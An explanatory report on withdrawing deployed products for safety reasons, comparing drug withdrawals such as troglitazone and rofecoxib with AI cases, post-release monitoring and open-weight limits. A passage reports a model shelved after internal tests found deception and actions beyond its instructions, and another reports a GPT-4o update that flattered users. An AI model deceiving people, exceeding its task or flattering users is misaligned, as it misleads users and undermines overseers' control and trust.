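# Withdrawing deployed AI products for safety, and what triggers it

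## What it means to withdraw an AI product

A company withdraws an artificial intelligence (AI) product when it stops supplying it after release because the product causes or threatens harm. The company may choose to do this, or a public authority may order it. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 over abusive output, and in 2022 Meta did the same with Galactica, a language model for scientists that invented research papers. Governments have kept records of withdrawn drugs and recalled cars and toys for decades, but official recall records for AI cover only a few product types. Knowledge of other AI withdrawals comes from case histories.

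Every withdrawal raises much the same questions: what event or finding prompted the decision (the trigger), who made it, how long it took, whether the company's public reason was the real one, and whether harm fell afterwards. The answers depend heavily on what counts as a withdrawal, and people use the term loosely. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015), a study of drugs that left the market because of deaths, counted both the products that makers gave up voluntarily and those whose licences regulators revoked. It noted that other writers call the second group "banned", "prohibited" or "recalled".

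### Withdrawal and the steps short of it

Most harmful products are never withdrawn, because makers and regulators can try milder measures first. Drug regulators can add a side effect to the label, add a warning, tell doctors which patients must not take the drug, or have the maker write to every doctor. Suspending or revoking the licence comes last. Onakpoya and colleagues point out that regulators can take these steps one after another or several at once.

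*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives a comparable list for AI developers who discover a danger after release. A developer can block particular users or cap the number of requests per hour. It can remove functions, such as by filtering out text that looks like malicious code or cutting the model's access to other software, and it can forbid high-stakes uses. The most severe measure in the paper is shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it.

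The table puts the main steps in order of severity, with the drug troglitazone, whose history follows, as the worked case.

| Step | What changes | Troglitazone | Equivalent for an AI product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Users learn of a danger; the product stays the same | Liver warning, United States, November 1997 | A notice that a chatbot's medical answers may be wrong |
| Changed instructions | Users must handle the product differently | More frequent liver tests, December 1997 and July 1998 | A new rule that a person must check the output |
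| Restriction | Fewer people can use the product, or it does less | Only patients whom other drugs had failed, June 1999 | Access for approved customers only, or a disabled function |
| Rollback | An earlier version replaces the current one | None | The previous model version returns |
| Suspension | Supply stops until someone settles a question | Britain, December 1997, as announced | The service goes offline pending a fix |
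| Withdrawal | Supply ends | United States, March 2000 | The service closes |

Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, has no real counterpart in medicine. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a developer may have to withdraw older versions too if nobody can tell whether going back would fix the problem.

Recall does not fit into this order because its severity varies. A recall is an official action to correct or take back units that users already have, and many recalls end in a repair, after which the owner keeps the product. Planned retirement is also separate. The maker ends supply on a date announced in advance, usually because something newer has replaced the product. Users lose the product as completely as they would in a withdrawal, and only the reason differs, so a maker can pass off one as the other.

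### Troglitazone in Britain and the United States

Troglitazone lowered blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes by making their bodies respond better to insulin. The Japanese company Sankyo developed it. Warner-Lambert sold it in the United States as Rezulin, through its Parke-Davis division, and Glaxo Wellcome sold it in Britain as Romozin. *The Pioglitazone Trek via Human PPAR Gamma* (Devchand, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug on 29 January 1997 and that sales began in March. The FDA later gave January as the start of marketing, probably because it was counting from approval.

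By 21 October the FDA had 35 reports of liver injury, including one death and one transplant, among roughly 500,000 American patients. On 3 November it announced the first label warning, in *Rezulin Labeling Changes* (1997), and recommended routine blood tests. Devchand and colleagues date the warning to 27 October. In Britain, where sales had begun that October, Glaxo Wellcome wrote to all doctors within weeks advising a liver test for new patients, and it withdrew the drug on 1 December. *Diabetes drug withdrawn* (Laurance, 1997) gave the company's worldwide count as 130 cases of liver damage and six deaths from liver failure, all in the United States and Japan and none among Britain's 5,000 patients.

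On the same day, Warner-Lambert (1997) told American doctors that the drug would stay on sale, with monthly liver tests for the first six months. The company said that it and the FDA had finished reviewing the worldwide safety data, the same data that Glaxo Wellcome was pausing to examine. It also contrasted the drug's limited use in Britain with more than 600,000 American prescriptions. The American figure did carry more statistical weight, but it also meant that Warner-Lambert had more sales to lose. The medical editorial *Morlocks and Eloi* reports that the company's shares fell 18.5 per cent on the British news and rallied when it became clear that American sales would continue.

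Over the next two years the United States moved up the table to stricter measures. In June 1998 a government diabetes institute dropped troglitazone from a large prevention trial after a volunteer died of liver failure, but pharmacies kept selling the drug. That July a Parke-Davis letter to doctors, *Important Drug Warning* (1998), extended the monthly tests from six months to eight. On 23 March 1999 Britain's Medicines Control Agency rejected Glaxo Wellcome's application to bring the drug back with closer liver monitoring, according to the trade report *FDA panel says Rezulin should not be used as monotherapy*. Three days later an FDA advisory panel favoured keeping it for a select group of patients. The FDA made that restriction official in June, in *New Labeling and Use Changes for Rezulin* (1999).

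American sales ended on 21 March 2000, two years and three months after British sales did. FDA (2000) attributed the timing to the arrival of two similar drugs, rosiglitazone and pioglitazone, which gave the same benefit with less liver damage. *Morlocks and Eloi* more harshly argues that anyone could have extrapolated the evidence behind the 2000 decision from data available in October 1997.

The FDA's final report of December 2000, which *Morlocks and Eloi* quotes at length, concluded that the milder steps had not protected patients in the meantime. The FDA found that doctors had not tested patients reliably even after the 1998 change. Testing would probably have prevented few cases anyway, because the injury could become irreversible within a month of a normal result. Parke-Davis had argued in July 1998 that the steps were working, since it had received few reports of new severe cases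 after the first warning, mostly in patients whose doctors may not have tested them as advised. But the drop in reports was weak evidence, because reporting falls off after any launch.

A warning or a new instruction therefore protects people only if they follow it and if following it prevents the harm. With troglitazone, neither condition was met. Restrictions are easier for an AI provider to enforce, because it can often build them into its software instead of relying on thousands of doctors to follow them. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, it limited access to the model's strongest hacking functions after rating the model a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own safety rules (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). It released the model two days later (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

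The British episode also shows that a suspension can become a withdrawal. The Pharma Letter's *Glaxo Wellcome suspends troglitazone availability* described the December 1997 step as a voluntary suspension, and Warner-Lambert called it temporary. It became permanent when the regulator refused to let the drug return. When an AI company "pauses" a feature, it is likewise unclear until later whether the feature has been withdrawn for good.

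### Who can withdraw a product

A company can withdraw a product it did not invent. Glaxo Wellcome sold troglitazone, another company's drug, under its own brand, and it could stop selling it in Britain while Warner-Lambert carried on in America. Many AI products work the same way. A business that builds a tutoring app on another company's model can drop the model or close the app while the model's developer continues to supply everyone else. App stores have a narrower power. Apple or Google can remove an app from its store, which stops new downloads, but copies already on phones generally keep working as long as the servers behind them respond.

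Regulators can order a product off the market or make continued supply unlawful. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy and the lack of age checks, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until it had met the authority's demands. Courts can order a company to stop selling a product, and lawsuits can make selling it expensive. *Morlocks and Eloi* cites an estimate that litigation over troglitazone cost the companies about US$750 million in legal fees and compensation. Campaigners can only press others to withdraw a product. The American consumer group Public Citizen petitioned the FDA to ban troglitazone in July 1998, almost 20 months before sales ended.

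It can be hard to say who withdrew a product. The FDA presented the withdrawal of Rezulin as its own action, while Devchand and colleagues describe it as voluntary. Both descriptions can be true, since companies sometimes withdraw a drug before the regulator forces them to, as Onakpoya and colleagues note. A "voluntary" withdrawal can be anything from a maker acting on its own initiative to one acting just after it has lost a dispute with its regulator.

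### Hosted and open-weight models

How effectively any of these parties can withdraw an AI model depends on where it runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, which receive each user's question and send back the model's reply. The provider can end supply by no longer passing questions to the model, which can cut off every user within minutes. O'Brien and colleagues report that Tay was withdrawn 16 hours after launch and Galactica after three days. Since shutting off access is quick, most of that time must have been spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

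A company that can switch a model off may still be unwilling to do so. Tay and Galactica were too new for anyone to depend on them. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate more once other businesses have built a model into their products, because a shutdown can break those products, drive customers to competitors and, in some industries, lead to deaths. They advise developers to arrange substitutes in advance and to list approved safety-critical customers who can keep access if everyone else loses it.

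Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The files contain the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, and a person who has them needs no further contact with the maker. The maker can delete its own download page, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. O'Brien and colleagues leave these models out of their scheme because the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for open-weight models. A hosted model can also become impossible to withdraw in any useful sense if thieves or insiders leak its weights, as happens in one of their imagined cases.

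### Not releasing a model at all

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the model it had launched at the start of that month. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the launch was planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

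This was a costly safety decision, but it was not a withdrawal, because the public had never had the model. The evidence came from internal tests rather than records of harm among customers, which researchers call postmarket evidence. If OpenAI had found the same behaviour in GPT-6 Astra after 3 September and closed the service, that would have been a withdrawal. Counting shelved models together with withdrawn ones would make estimates of how quickly companies react to harm less reliable, because a product that never launched has no launch date to count from. Shelving a model also does not remove every risk, because its developer may still run it internally. Jain described the company's aim as safe development both in-house and in products shipped to users.

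### How long a withdrawal takes

Studies divide the time from a product's launch to its withdrawal into two periods. The first runs from launch to the first report of harm and reflects how quickly a danger comes to light. The second runs from that report to the withdrawal and reflects how quickly people act on what they know. The total is the figure most often reported alone, but it does not show whether detection or action was slow.

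For troglitazone in the United States, the first stretch, from launch to the first report of harm, lasted less than eight months, from March 1997 to some point before the FDA's count of 21 October. The second, from that report to withdrawal, lasted at least 29 months, and the whole process took three years. These numbers depend on where each stretch is taken to start and stop. The label at launch disclosed that 20 patients in the company's trials had stopped treatment because of abnormal liver tests, and that two of them had developed jaundice. If that counts as the first report of harm, the first stretch disappears and the entire delay was in acting on it.

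The choice of end date matters just as much. Onakpoya and colleagues measured their second interval from the first reported death to the first withdrawal in any country. By that rule, the interval for troglitazone ends with the British withdrawal, about nine months after the American launch, though Americans went on taking the drug for more than two years afterward.

Because a few products take extremely long to withdraw, an average can mislead, and researchers often report a median instead. If seven products left the market 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 19 and 91 months after launch, the average is 20 months, longer than six of the seven took. The median is the middle value in order, here 8 months. The interquartile range describes the spread of the middle half. Here it runs from 3 months, the median of the three shortest times, to 19 months, the median of the three longest, though some statistical software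 uses rules that give slightly different ends. Replacing 91 months with 900 would change neither the median nor the interquartile range, but it would push the average above 11 years. Drug records contain cases that extreme. Onakpoya and colleagues found 127 years between the first recorded use of ethyl nitrite, in 1850, and the first reported death from it.

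## How evidence of harm builds up after release

A danger can stay hidden for years because pre-release tests involve far fewer people than the product will reach. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how large a risk such tests could miss. If nobody among n people in a trial suffers a given harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. When each person runs a risk p, the chance that all n people escape harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

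Suppose 3,000 patients try a drug before approval and none develops liver failure. The upper bound on the risk is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. At that risk, troglitazone's first 500,000 American patients would have had 500 cases. The true risk may be far lower or zero, but a trial of 3,000 people can easily miss a rare harm. If a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000, there is a 74 per cent chance that no case will occur in a trial of that size.

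The same arithmetic applies to an AI model. In a hypothetical example, a developer runs 10,000 test conversations, finds no dangerous answers, and releases the model to a public that holds 100 million conversations with it a day. The upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is 3 in 10,000, so the test result is compatible with up to 30,000 dangerous answers a day. To lower the bound to one a day, the developer would need 300 million test conversations without a dangerous answer.

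The rule also assumes that the people in the test resemble the people who later use the product, and often they do not. Rofecoxib, a painkiller that the American company Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004, raised the risk of heart attacks. Few volunteers in its arthritis trials had a history of heart disease, but more than 40 per cent of the patients who took it under Tennessee's public insurance programme for people on low incomes did. Those patients had heart attacks at eight times the volunteers' rate. If the drug multiplied the risk equally in both groups, it caused one extra heart attack a year for every 556 people like the volunteers and one for every 70 like the Tennessee patients. AI developers face a similar gap if their testers hold short, orderly conversations and their customers hold long ones late at night.

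### Spontaneous reports

Once a drug is on sale, much of the early evidence of harm comes from spontaneous reports, which people send in unprompted when they suspect a medicine has caused a symptom. A doctor, pharmacist, patient or manufacturer can send a report to a national scheme, such as Britain's Yellow Card scheme, where the drug and the reaction get standard codes so that a computer can count matching cases. More than 100 countries also contribute to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database, which held over nine million reports by 2010, according to Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* Reviewers scan the counts regularly, often monthly, and read the individual reports behind any combination of drug and reaction that looks unusual.

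Most suspected drug reactions are never reported. The standard review, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), covered 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for reactions, for instance on hospital wards, and then checked how many had reached a reporting scheme. The median share that went unreported was 94 per cent, with an interquartile range of 82 to 98 per cent. In general practice the median fell from 95 per cent for all reactions to 80 per cent for the more serious ones, but in hospitals it stayed at 95 per cent even for serious reactions.

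The share of adverse drug reactions that gets reported varies widely between studies. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian count of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. The national scheme received reports of only 4 per cent of them. The paper also cites an Australian hospital that reported 71.6 per cent of its severe skin reactions. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review that had strongly linked failure to report with health workers' knowledge and attitudes. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) lists forgetfulness, conflicts of interest and unfamiliarity with the forms among the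 explanations. Case reports are limited evidence, but they were the best evidence behind 71 per cent of the withdrawals in that study.

Reports cannot give a rate of harm, because the number of people harmed and the number exposed are both unknown. The FDA received 35 early reports of liver injury from troglitazone. If doctors were reporting between 2 and 18 per cent of cases, the range that the middle half of the studies implies, the true number was between about 190 and 1,750. Some reported illnesses are also not caused by the drug. The number of people exposed is uncertain because a prescription does not show whether anyone took the tablets or for how long.

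### The proportional reporting ratio

Reports of side effects don't show how many people took a drug, so regulators compare reports with other reports. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) developed the method on Yellow Card data. The ratio is the share of a drug's reports that name a particular reaction, divided by the same share for the other drugs in the database.

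| | Reports naming liver damage | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug in question | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Liver damage makes up 20 per cent of reports for the drug and 5 per cent of reports for all other drugs, so the ratio is 4. If doctors fail to report nine in ten reactions, and the rate is the same for every drug and every kind of reaction, the ratio doesn't change.

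Evans and colleagues raised an alert when a combination had at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce, and chance alone would produce a value of 4 or more slightly less than 1 time in 20. The example's value is about 46. In May 2026, *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* still used these minimums to screen Japanese reports on antibiotics for resistant infections, with an added correction for the many combinations tested.

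An alert is a reason to investigate. Evans and colleagues applied the method to 15 new drugs and got 481 alerts. Of these, 70 per cent were for known reactions and 13 per cent probably came from the disease being treated. Only 17 per cent, about 80 alerts, needed further work.

The ratio can also miss a real danger. Suppose the drug in the table begins to cause a harmless but irritating rash, and 300 patients report it. Liver damage now accounts for 20 of 400 reports, or 5 per cent, and the ratio drops to 1, although the drug is as dangerous to the liver as before. A ratio of 4 also does not mean that patients on the drug are four times as likely to suffer liver damage, because the table counts reports rather than patients.

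The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) warns that low alert thresholds produce more alerts than staff can examine, while high ones delay or prevent the discovery of real drug reactions. It recommends setting the criteria in advance as far as possible.

The European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) compared statistical screening with the usual methods on the agency's own database. Between September 2003 and March 2007, manufacturers and regulators added 405 medically important reactions to the official descriptions of 191 products. Screening would have flagged 217 of them an average of 2.45 years earlier than the usual methods did, and 79 later. It would have required 7.2 investigations for every reaction caught early, which is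 a manageable workload for a regulator. But the other 109 reactions, more than a quarter of the total, never triggered an alert in the study period, so screening could only supplement the other methods.

### Rofecoxib from 2000 to 2004

Spontaneous reports are worst at catching harms like the heart attacks caused by the arthritis drug rofecoxib. Doctors suspect a new drug when a healthy person's liver fails, but not when a 70-year-old with arthritis has a heart attack, because heart attacks are common at that age.

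The first strong evidence came from VIGOR, a trial that Merck submitted to the FDA in June 2000. It compared 4,047 arthritis patients on rofecoxib with 4,029 on naproxen, an older painkiller. About 0.5 per cent of the rofecoxib group had heart attacks, against 0.1 per cent of the naproxen group. Because no group took a placebo, the trial could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, as aspirin does. The investigators published the result in a journal as a benefit of naproxen. In 2005 the journal's editors disclosed that somebody had deleted some of the data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before its submission.

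For naproxen alone to explain a fivefold gap in heart attacks, it would have had to prevent four in five of them. A 2004 pooled analysis of eleven observational studies estimated that naproxen reduced the risk by about 14 per cent, and studies funded by Merck tended to find larger effects than the rest.

Other evidence did not reach the public promptly. In April 2001, Merck's internal analysis of two placebo-controlled trials found 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on rofecoxib and 12 among 1,078 on placebo. The safety report Merck gave the FDA that July listed 29 deaths on rofecoxib and 17 on placebo. The counts differ because the internal analysis followed everyone who had entered the trials, while the FDA report covered patients only while they were on treatment. Counting only deaths during treatment can hide harm if a drug makes people ill and they stop taking it before they die.

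In April 2002 rofecoxib's American label gained a warning about heart attacks and strokes, but sales still reached US$2.5 billion in 2003. The trial that led to the drug's withdrawal, APPROVe, tested whether three years of rofecoxib stopped bowel growths from returning. According to *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), it enrolled 2,587 patients and compared the drug with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain a difference in risk. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) cites 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, saying that the risk appeared only after 18 months of use.

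### When the risk became visible

Five weeks later, Swiss and British researchers published a cumulative meta-analysis of rofecoxib. A meta-analysis pools the results of many trials. A cumulative one adds them in the order they became available and recalculates at each step, to show what a reader could have known on any given date. The researchers used 18 trials in patients with arthritis or back pain, and dated each by its first appearance in FDA files, at a conference or in print.

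A pooled analysis of rofecoxib trials found that the increased risk of heart attack became statistically significant in 2000, once the VIGOR trial was included. By the end of that year, the trials covered 20,742 patients and 52 heart attacks, and patients on rofecoxib had 2.3 times the risk of those on other treatments (95 per cent confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). Another year of data barely changed the estimate. The researchers concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier than it did.

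That conclusion depends on whether it was fair to pool trials against naproxen with trials against placebo. The naproxen comparisons gave a relative risk of 2.93, while the placebo comparisons gave 1.04, or almost no increase. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two, but with only 64 heart attacks across all the trials, their test had little power to detect one. The placebo estimate was also so imprecise that the true risk could have been anywhere from a third to three times that of placebo. Two earlier pooled analyses from Merck's own laboratories had found no general increase. The 2004 group suggested that these had diluted the signal by combining heart attacks with other events. Its own trials showed almost no difference in strokes, so counting strokes together with heart attacks would make an increase in heart attacks look smaller.

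Merck's chief executive told a US Senate committee in November 2004 that, until APPROVe, the combined trials had shown no difference from placebo in confirmed heart events. Joseph Ross of Mount Sinai School of Medicine and colleagues later checked this claim against published and unpublished data, as Medical Xpress (2009) reported. They pooled 30 placebo-controlled trials that Merck had run and counted deaths as well as clot-related events such as heart attacks and strokes. According to HealthDay, by December 2000, with 21 trials complete, patients on rofecoxib had 2.18 times the rate of such events. The estimated excess was 35 per cent by June 2001, 39 per cent by April 2002 and 43 per cent by September 2004. The December 2000 estimate was larger because it was based on few events.

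Merck told MDedge that the analysis "used flawed methods and reached incorrect conclusions". All of its authors had at some point consulted for people suing the company. Critics without such ties also saw room for doubt. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* held that no sufficiently large randomised trial had given conclusive evidence before APPROVe.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Nobody had conclusive proof in 2000, but a large trial had found a fivefold difference, an innocent explanation required naproxen to work implausibly well, and the millions of people using the drug had alternatives. That was enough to justify a prominent warning and a large placebo-controlled trial designed to settle the matter. The case for full withdrawal was weaker in 2000 but grew stronger through 2001 and 2002.

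Spontaneous reports contributed almost nothing to this debate. Patadia and colleagues found that VigiBase received its first report of a heart attack with rofecoxib as the suspect in the last quarter of 2003. The combination crossed the alert threshold a year later, after the withdrawal. Reports then rose sharply, eventually reaching 2,422. About 93 per cent of those heart attacks had happened before the drug left the market, but people reported them only after newspapers and lawyers had linked them to rofecoxib. A rise in reports can therefore reflect publicity rather than new harm.

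Medical records gave a different picture, because hospitals record heart attacks whether or not anyone suspects a drug. Patadia and colleagues searched European databases covering 30 million people, some of which link the medicines that pharmacies dispense to hospital diagnoses. In data up to the third quarter of 2000, patients had 4.5 times the risk of a heart attack while taking rofecoxib as while not taking it. The method did not adjust for other differences between users and non-users, so those differences may explain part of the excess risk. The researchers estimate that collecting the data would have taken another six months to a year.

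Moslemzadeh and colleagues repeated the exercise on British general practice records with two designs that handle such differences better. In one, they compared 3,218 rofecoxib users who had suffered a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar users who had not. In the other, a case-crossover study, they checked whether each patient was more likely to be on rofecoxib in the three months before the event than in earlier three-month periods. The case-crossover design showed a clear excess risk after the drug had been on the market for two years, and the comparison between patients showed one after three.

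The two-year figure, almost four times the risk, deserves some caution. Use of the drug was growing, so patients were more likely to be on it in the later period anyway, and the estimate fell to 1.83 over the full five years. All of these researchers also knew in advance which drug and which harm to look for, whereas a regulator in 2000 would have been searching thousands of combinations of drug and harm.

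### Monitoring AI after release

AI companies have similar sources of evidence. User ratings resemble spontaneous reports, and both depend on people noticing the harm. Ratings can also be positive when a product does harm. Unlike a patient with liver failure, someone whose delusion a chatbot has confirmed may well praise the product. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and rolled the update back within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI later found that it had given more weight in training to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that users who tried the update before its general release had liked it.

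Automated monitoring is closer to searching medical records. A provider runs a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, over conversations and counts those that look dangerous. Because the provider knows how many conversations it checked, it can calculate a rate, which spontaneous reports don't allow. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It then reported 800 million weekly users, so this was more than a million people. The figure measures distress among users, but it doesn't show how many of them the chatbot made better or worse.

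When a harm is rare, most of a classifier's alarms can also be false. If 1 in 10,000 of the invented service's 100 million daily conversations is truly dangerous, there are 10,000 dangerous conversations a day. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will raise about 9,000 correct alarms and a million false ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, compared with the European regulator's one in seven. A small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can badly distort an estimate of how common the harm is. If the company believes the rate is 1.01 per cent when it is really 1.00 per cent, it will estimate that there are no dangerous conversations. Providers can have people check a random sample of alarms, or pass flagged conversations to a slower and more accurate model.

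A classifier detects only the category its designers chose. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system that avoids this limit by using a model to summarise conversations and group similar ones, so that staff can spot unexpected patterns without reading private chats. Neither technique works on an open-weight model, because the maker never sees the conversations.

Outsiders have less evidence to work with. The AI Incident Database, public since 2020, collects accounts of harm largely from news coverage, much as medical journals publish striking single cases. Journalists favour new or tragic cases, so the hundredth similar case may get no article. A researcher could in principle calculate a reporting ratio from these accounts, for example by comparing the share of reports on one chatbot that mention self-harm with the share for other chatbots. But the European guidance assumes that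 the comparison reports come from a diverse set of products, most of them unconnected with the harm. If a few similar chatbots supply most of the reports and share the same fault, the ratio for each will look normal.

In an outside audit, as in a trial, the auditors decide what to test and know how many tests they ran. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published an audit of ChatGPT based on prompts from researchers posing as 13-year-olds. The researchers judged 53 per cent of 1,200 responses harmful. Such an audit can show that safeguards fail, and a company can repeat it after a repair, but it can't show how often children receive harmful answers, because the auditors wrote the prompts to probe for failure.

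### Why drug methods transfer only in part

Evidence of harm can build up much faster for an AI product than for a drug. Patients took rofecoxib for months or years before enough heart attacks had occurred to count as evidence. In the invented service, a harm that occurs once in 10 million conversations happens ten times on the first day. Evidence accumulates as fast as the damage, so most of the delay is in recognising the evidence. According to the European guidance, reports rise when use grows rapidly or a product attracts publicity, even without any new danger. A raw count of complaints in the first week after a fast launch therefore reveals little.

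AI products also change while people are using them. A rofecoxib tablet of a given strength was the same in 1999 as in 2004, so researchers could pool trials from different years. A chatbot can keep its name while its provider replaces the model, rewrites its standing instructions or connects it to new tools, so an audit may describe a version that no longer exists. A report of harm that omits the version is almost as uninformative as a drug report that omits the drug, and users often can't find out which version answered them.

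The same changeability is an advantage for a provider that keeps good records. It can send an update to a random 1 per cent of users and compare them with everyone else, which amounts to a randomised trial. It can also compare the same users before and after an update, as the case-crossover study compared patients with themselves. These comparisons reveal harm only if the provider measures it, and in April 2025 OpenAI's early comparison mainly measured whether people liked the new version.

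The hardest problem is showing that the product caused the harm. Many of the harms that people suspect chatbots of causing, such as worsening delusions, self-harm or disastrous financial decisions, are also common without chatbots, just as heart attacks are common without the painkiller rofecoxib. A single case therefore proves little, and people already in distress may be more likely to seek out a chatbot. With rofecoxib, researchers could at least link records of who took the drug to records of who fell ill. For AI, the provider holds the conversations, while the hospital, the bank or the family knows what happened next. Researchers have no established way to connect the two, and doing so would mean linking people's private conversations to their medical or financial records.

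## Records of withdrawn drugs

Merck withdrew rofecoxib after a randomised trial, but most withdrawn drugs were removed on much weaker evidence. For a 2016 review, Onakpoya and colleagues searched the World Health Organization's list of banned and restricted products, reference books on side effects, medical databases and regulators' websites, including those of Britain and Ghana. They found 644 withdrawn products and excluded 182, mainly herbal or non-prescription products and drugs that their makers had withdrawn for purely commercial reasons. The remaining 462 had been withdrawn in at least one country because of a suspected adverse reaction.

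The researchers graded the best evidence available before each withdrawal on a five-step scale, from reasoning about how a drug works, through case reports, up to systematic reviews of trials. The best evidence was case reports for 330 products (71 per cent), randomised trials for 27 and systematic reviews for six. The case-report grade also includes case-control studies, which compare people who suffered a harm with similar people who did not, so a few of the 330 withdrawals may have had stronger support than case reports. The grades cover only the published evidence the researchers could find, and regulators may also have seen unpublished company data.

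Reliance on case reports fell with each decade of launch:

| Launched | Withdrawn products | Case reports were the best evidence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 68 | 58 | 85% |
| 1960s | 88 | 65 | 74% |
| 1970s | 77 | 54 | 70% |
| 1980s | 50 | 34 | 68% |
| 1990s | 45 | 27 | 60% |
| 2000–2008 | 26 | 9 | 35% |

The steepest fall is in the bottom row, which has only 26 products. The true share there could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 54 per cent, so the direction of the trend is more certain than its size. The paper's text wrongly gives 64 per cent for the 1990s, although 27 of 45 is 60 per cent. One of its tables is also mislabelled. The heading says it covers drugs launched since 1950, but it covers only the 286 launched since 1960. The correct total since 1950 is 354.

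### Years from launch to withdrawal

For each product, Onakpoya and colleagues recorded the dates of its launch, the first published report of the reaction, and the first withdrawal in any country. The table gives the median number of years between these dates, with the interquartile range in brackets.

| Interval | All 462 products | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 (2–20) | 4 (1–10) |
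| First report to first withdrawal | 6 (1–15) | 3 (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 (6–34) | 10 (3–19) |

The median waits of 8 and 6 years add up to 14 years, not the 18 in the bottom row. Medians, unlike averages, need not add up, because the drug in the middle of one ranking is often not in the middle of another. Suppose three drugs wait 2, 4 and 20 years for a first report, and then 15, 3 and 1 years for withdrawal. The median waits are 4 and 3 years, but the total waits are 17, 7 and 21 years, with a median of 17. A long wait at either stage is enough to make the total long, so long totals are more common than long waits at any one stage. For the same reason, the table does not show that a typical drug spent 8 of its 18 years undetected.

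Among drugs launched after 1960, at least a quarter were withdrawn from at least one market in the same calendar year as the first report, and another quarter took eight years or more.

### Drugs linked to deaths

A 2015 review by Onakpoya and colleagues studied 95 drugs for which a regulator or manufacturer had cited deaths as a reason for withdrawal. For 72 of the drugs (76 per cent), doctors published the first report of a death. Another 17 first reports went directly to regulators, and only two came from clinical trials. Case reports were again the main evidence, for 79 of the 95 drugs.

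The review measured the time from the first reported death to withdrawal for the 81 drugs launched after 1950. Makers or regulators withdrew 31 of them (38 per cent) within a year and 12 (15 per cent) during the second year. The other 38 (47 per cent) stayed on sale for more than two years. The delay did not consistently shorten over six decades, even though first reports of deaths came sooner for newer drugs.

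Some of the longest delays involved overdoses. Drugs that killed people at normal doses left the market an average of 4 years after the first reported death, compared with 13 years for the 12 drugs withdrawn because of fatal overdoses. Regulators have good reason to treat the two cases differently, since a drug that is safe at the prescribed dose may still be worth having. But the distinction also lets a maker blame users for a danger that a safer product would not pose.

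Few researchers follow up on published reports of suspected drug reactions. Onakpoya and colleagues cite a survey of 63 suspected reactions that five medical journals published as case reports in 1997. Nobody had evaluated 52 of them in detail, and controlled studies supported the suspected link in only three. Much of the time between a first report and a withdrawal may therefore pass without anyone testing whether the drug caused the reaction.

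### Drugs that stayed on sale

The Oxford lists include only drugs that were eventually withdrawn, so they cannot show how likely regulators are to withdraw a drug that causes a particular harm. Liver damage was the most common reason in the 2016 review, behind 81 withdrawals, but the lists leave out every drug that damages the liver and stayed on sale. The 47 per cent figure has the same weakness. Many drugs are linked to a suspected death in a report but turn out not to have caused it, or to be dangerous but worth keeping. Without knowing how many, no one can say whether acting on the first death would mostly remove dangerous drugs or useful ones. Onakpoya and colleagues recommend that regulators consider a temporary suspension when a death is reported, but they accept that a single report would not necessarily justify withdrawal.

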